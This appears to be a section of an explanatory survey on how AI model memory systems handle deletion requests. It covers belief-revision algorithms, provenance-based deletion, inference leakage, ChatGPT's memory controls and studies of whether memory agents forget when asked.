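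In a pure belief base, conclusions disappear when their support is removed because the base never stored them separately. Assistants store conclusions, so deleting "I'm pregnant" can leave behind the note "avoids raw fish". Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle helped develop in 1979, deal with this by recording the reasons for each belief.

Alechina, Jago and Logan, in *Resource-bounded belief revision and contraction*, a 2005 paper, give an algorithm for agents that store simple facts and derive others by if-then rules. Each fact has two lists: the reasons for it, and the reasons in which it serves as a premise. To contract by p, the agent does the following:

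1. It deletes every recorded reason that uses p as a premise.
2. It goes through the reasons for p. If p was an observation, it deletes that reason. If p came from other facts, it contracts by the weakest of them in the same way.
3. It deletes p.

This basic version leaves "avoids raw fish" in memory after the reason for it is gone. A second version also deletes any belief that has lost its last reason, then checks the beliefs that depended on it. Deleting "I'm pregnant" would then also delete "avoids raw fish", but it would keep "avoids wine" if the user had separately said that wine gives them headaches.

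Both versions run in time O(kr + n), where n is the number of stored facts, r the number of rules and k the largest number of premises in a rule. The basic algorithm meets every basic contraction postulate except Recovery. Suppose the memory holds the facts that a user orders only vegetarian dishes and that the user is vegetarian, and a rule derives the second from the first. Contracting by "vegetarian" also removes the fact about the orders, since otherwise the rule would derive "vegetarian" again. Adding "vegetarian" back doesn't restore the fact about the orders, which violates Recovery.

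The example also shows a weakness of the algorithm when it is used for preference memories. A user who says "I never said I was vegetarian" may have placed those orders, in which case the rule that generalised from them is wrong. Alechina and colleagues treat rules as part of the agent's program, so their algorithm would delete a true record and keep the bad rule.

They propose satisfying Recovery by redefining expansion so that the system saves the memory before each contraction and restores it if the very next operation adds the same fact back, like an undo button. This suits the latchkey example and accidental deletions, and it doesn't restore the memory about the flatmate's prawns a month later. Park rejects Recovery for Kumiho but also provides an explicit rollback.

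### When a language model wrote the conclusions

A language model's output doesn't show which messages led to a summary, so Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, records every message the model was given when it wrote a reply. When the user deletes a message, DeLLM also deletes every reply that depended on it, directly or through other replies. In a test with invented personal facts, accuracy on the deleted facts fell from 100% to 2.5%, while accuracy on the others stayed at 100%. Deleting messages by their similarity to the request worked less well. In a smaller test, a similarity threshold loose enough to match DeLLM's deletion rate cut accuracy on the other facts to 25.8%.

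If a memory's record lists every message the model saw when writing it, deleting a few messages can remove many memories. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) estimates that if a user deletes a random share p of messages, a memory based on f messages survives with probability (1 − p)^f. With 1% of messages deleted, a memory based on four messages survives 96% of the time, and one based on 130 survives 27% of the time. In the paper's main experiment, deleting 1% of messages removed 73.0% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time.

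Many of those lost memories never contained the deleted information, so the method violates the spirit of Core-Retainment. Losing them is reasonable when the user wants a door code removed, but not when they only withdraw a seat preference. The system can reduce the loss by having the model write new summaries from the surviving messages.

Recorded reasons also don't capture connections between a user's own messages. "I usually run next to the Seine" isn't derived from "I live in Paris", but it still reveals the city. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) builds 456 secrets into long conversations, each with about sixteen minimal combinations of ordinary messages that reveal it. A deletion succeeds only if it removes the original disclosure and leaves no combination intact, which is the condition for kernel contraction applied to conversations.

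When the researchers deleted only the disclosure, models given the surviving evidence still recovered 85% to 99% of the secrets. Deleting ten more messages, which a model chose from twenty search results, left 39% to 76% recoverable, although five well-chosen deletions would always have been enough. The models were given only the relevant messages, so these figures measure what a determined reader could work out, and an assistant's ordinary search reveals less.

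Deleting a fact and everything inferred from it may also remove things the user wants to keep. For example, a user who asks an assistant to forget a pregnancy may still want restaurants with good alcohol-free drinks.

### Hide, archive or erase

OpenAI's help page shows how much depends on which control a ChatGPT user chooses:

| What the user does | Effect | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less | The original source |
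| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that memory for personalisation | Mentions in past chats, and logs for up to 30 days |
| Deletes a chat | The chat goes | A separate saved memory made from it |
| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The remembered information in the summary goes | Past chats, which can supply new memories if the user turns memory on again |

To remove a saved memory fully, the user has to delete the memory and the chat where they first shared the information. They also have to remove the information from anywhere else it appears, including the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps.

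Ohrimenko found similar gaps in other products. Copilot referred to a fact after the user had removed it from saved memories, because the chat still contained it. Gemini let the user delete individual prompts, but its replies to them still contained the information. These are single demonstrations, so they show that the failures happen but not how often.

Kumiho archives old revisions, and Mem0's newer design adds new facts without overwriting old ones. Keeping the old version is useful when a user corrects a preference, because the assistant can later explain why it once recommended a vegetarian restaurant, but it's unsuitable when the user wants a secret erased. Ameur and colleagues found that the delete function in version 2.2.1 of Mem0's open-source software copies the deleted text into a history table. Their system encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of its sources,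 so destroying one source's key makes everything derived from it unreadable, including copies in backups. An attacker with all the files and current keys recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion and none after key destruction. The method doesn't help if the user repeated the secret in another message.

Asking an assistant in conversation to forget something is even less reliable. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems on 135 such requests, and no system fully satisfied more than 1.5% of them. The standard was strict, since a system had to remember the fact in a control conversation, resist several kinds of extraction and preserve unrelated facts. Some systems stored the request like any other message, while LangMem, with one of the models, also deleted facts that nobody had asked it to remove. When users replaced an old value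 with a new one, systems using the two stronger models usually gave the new value, but often revealed the old one when asked questions designed to extract it. These results don't show that the systems' delete buttons fail.

Some users have a legal claim to erasure, which goes further than a change of belief. Zhang and colleagues note that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation includes this right. Xie and colleagues add that deleting inferences about a person is a recognised difficulty in data protection law.

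A user who says "Forget that" may want the assistant to stop mentioning something, correct a belief or delete the stored data. Ohrimenko suggests showing the user the matching messages, and everything derived from them, before deleting anything. Asking is worth the interruption because a wrong deletion is permanent, and an incomplete one may leave the user believing that a secret is gone when it is still stored.
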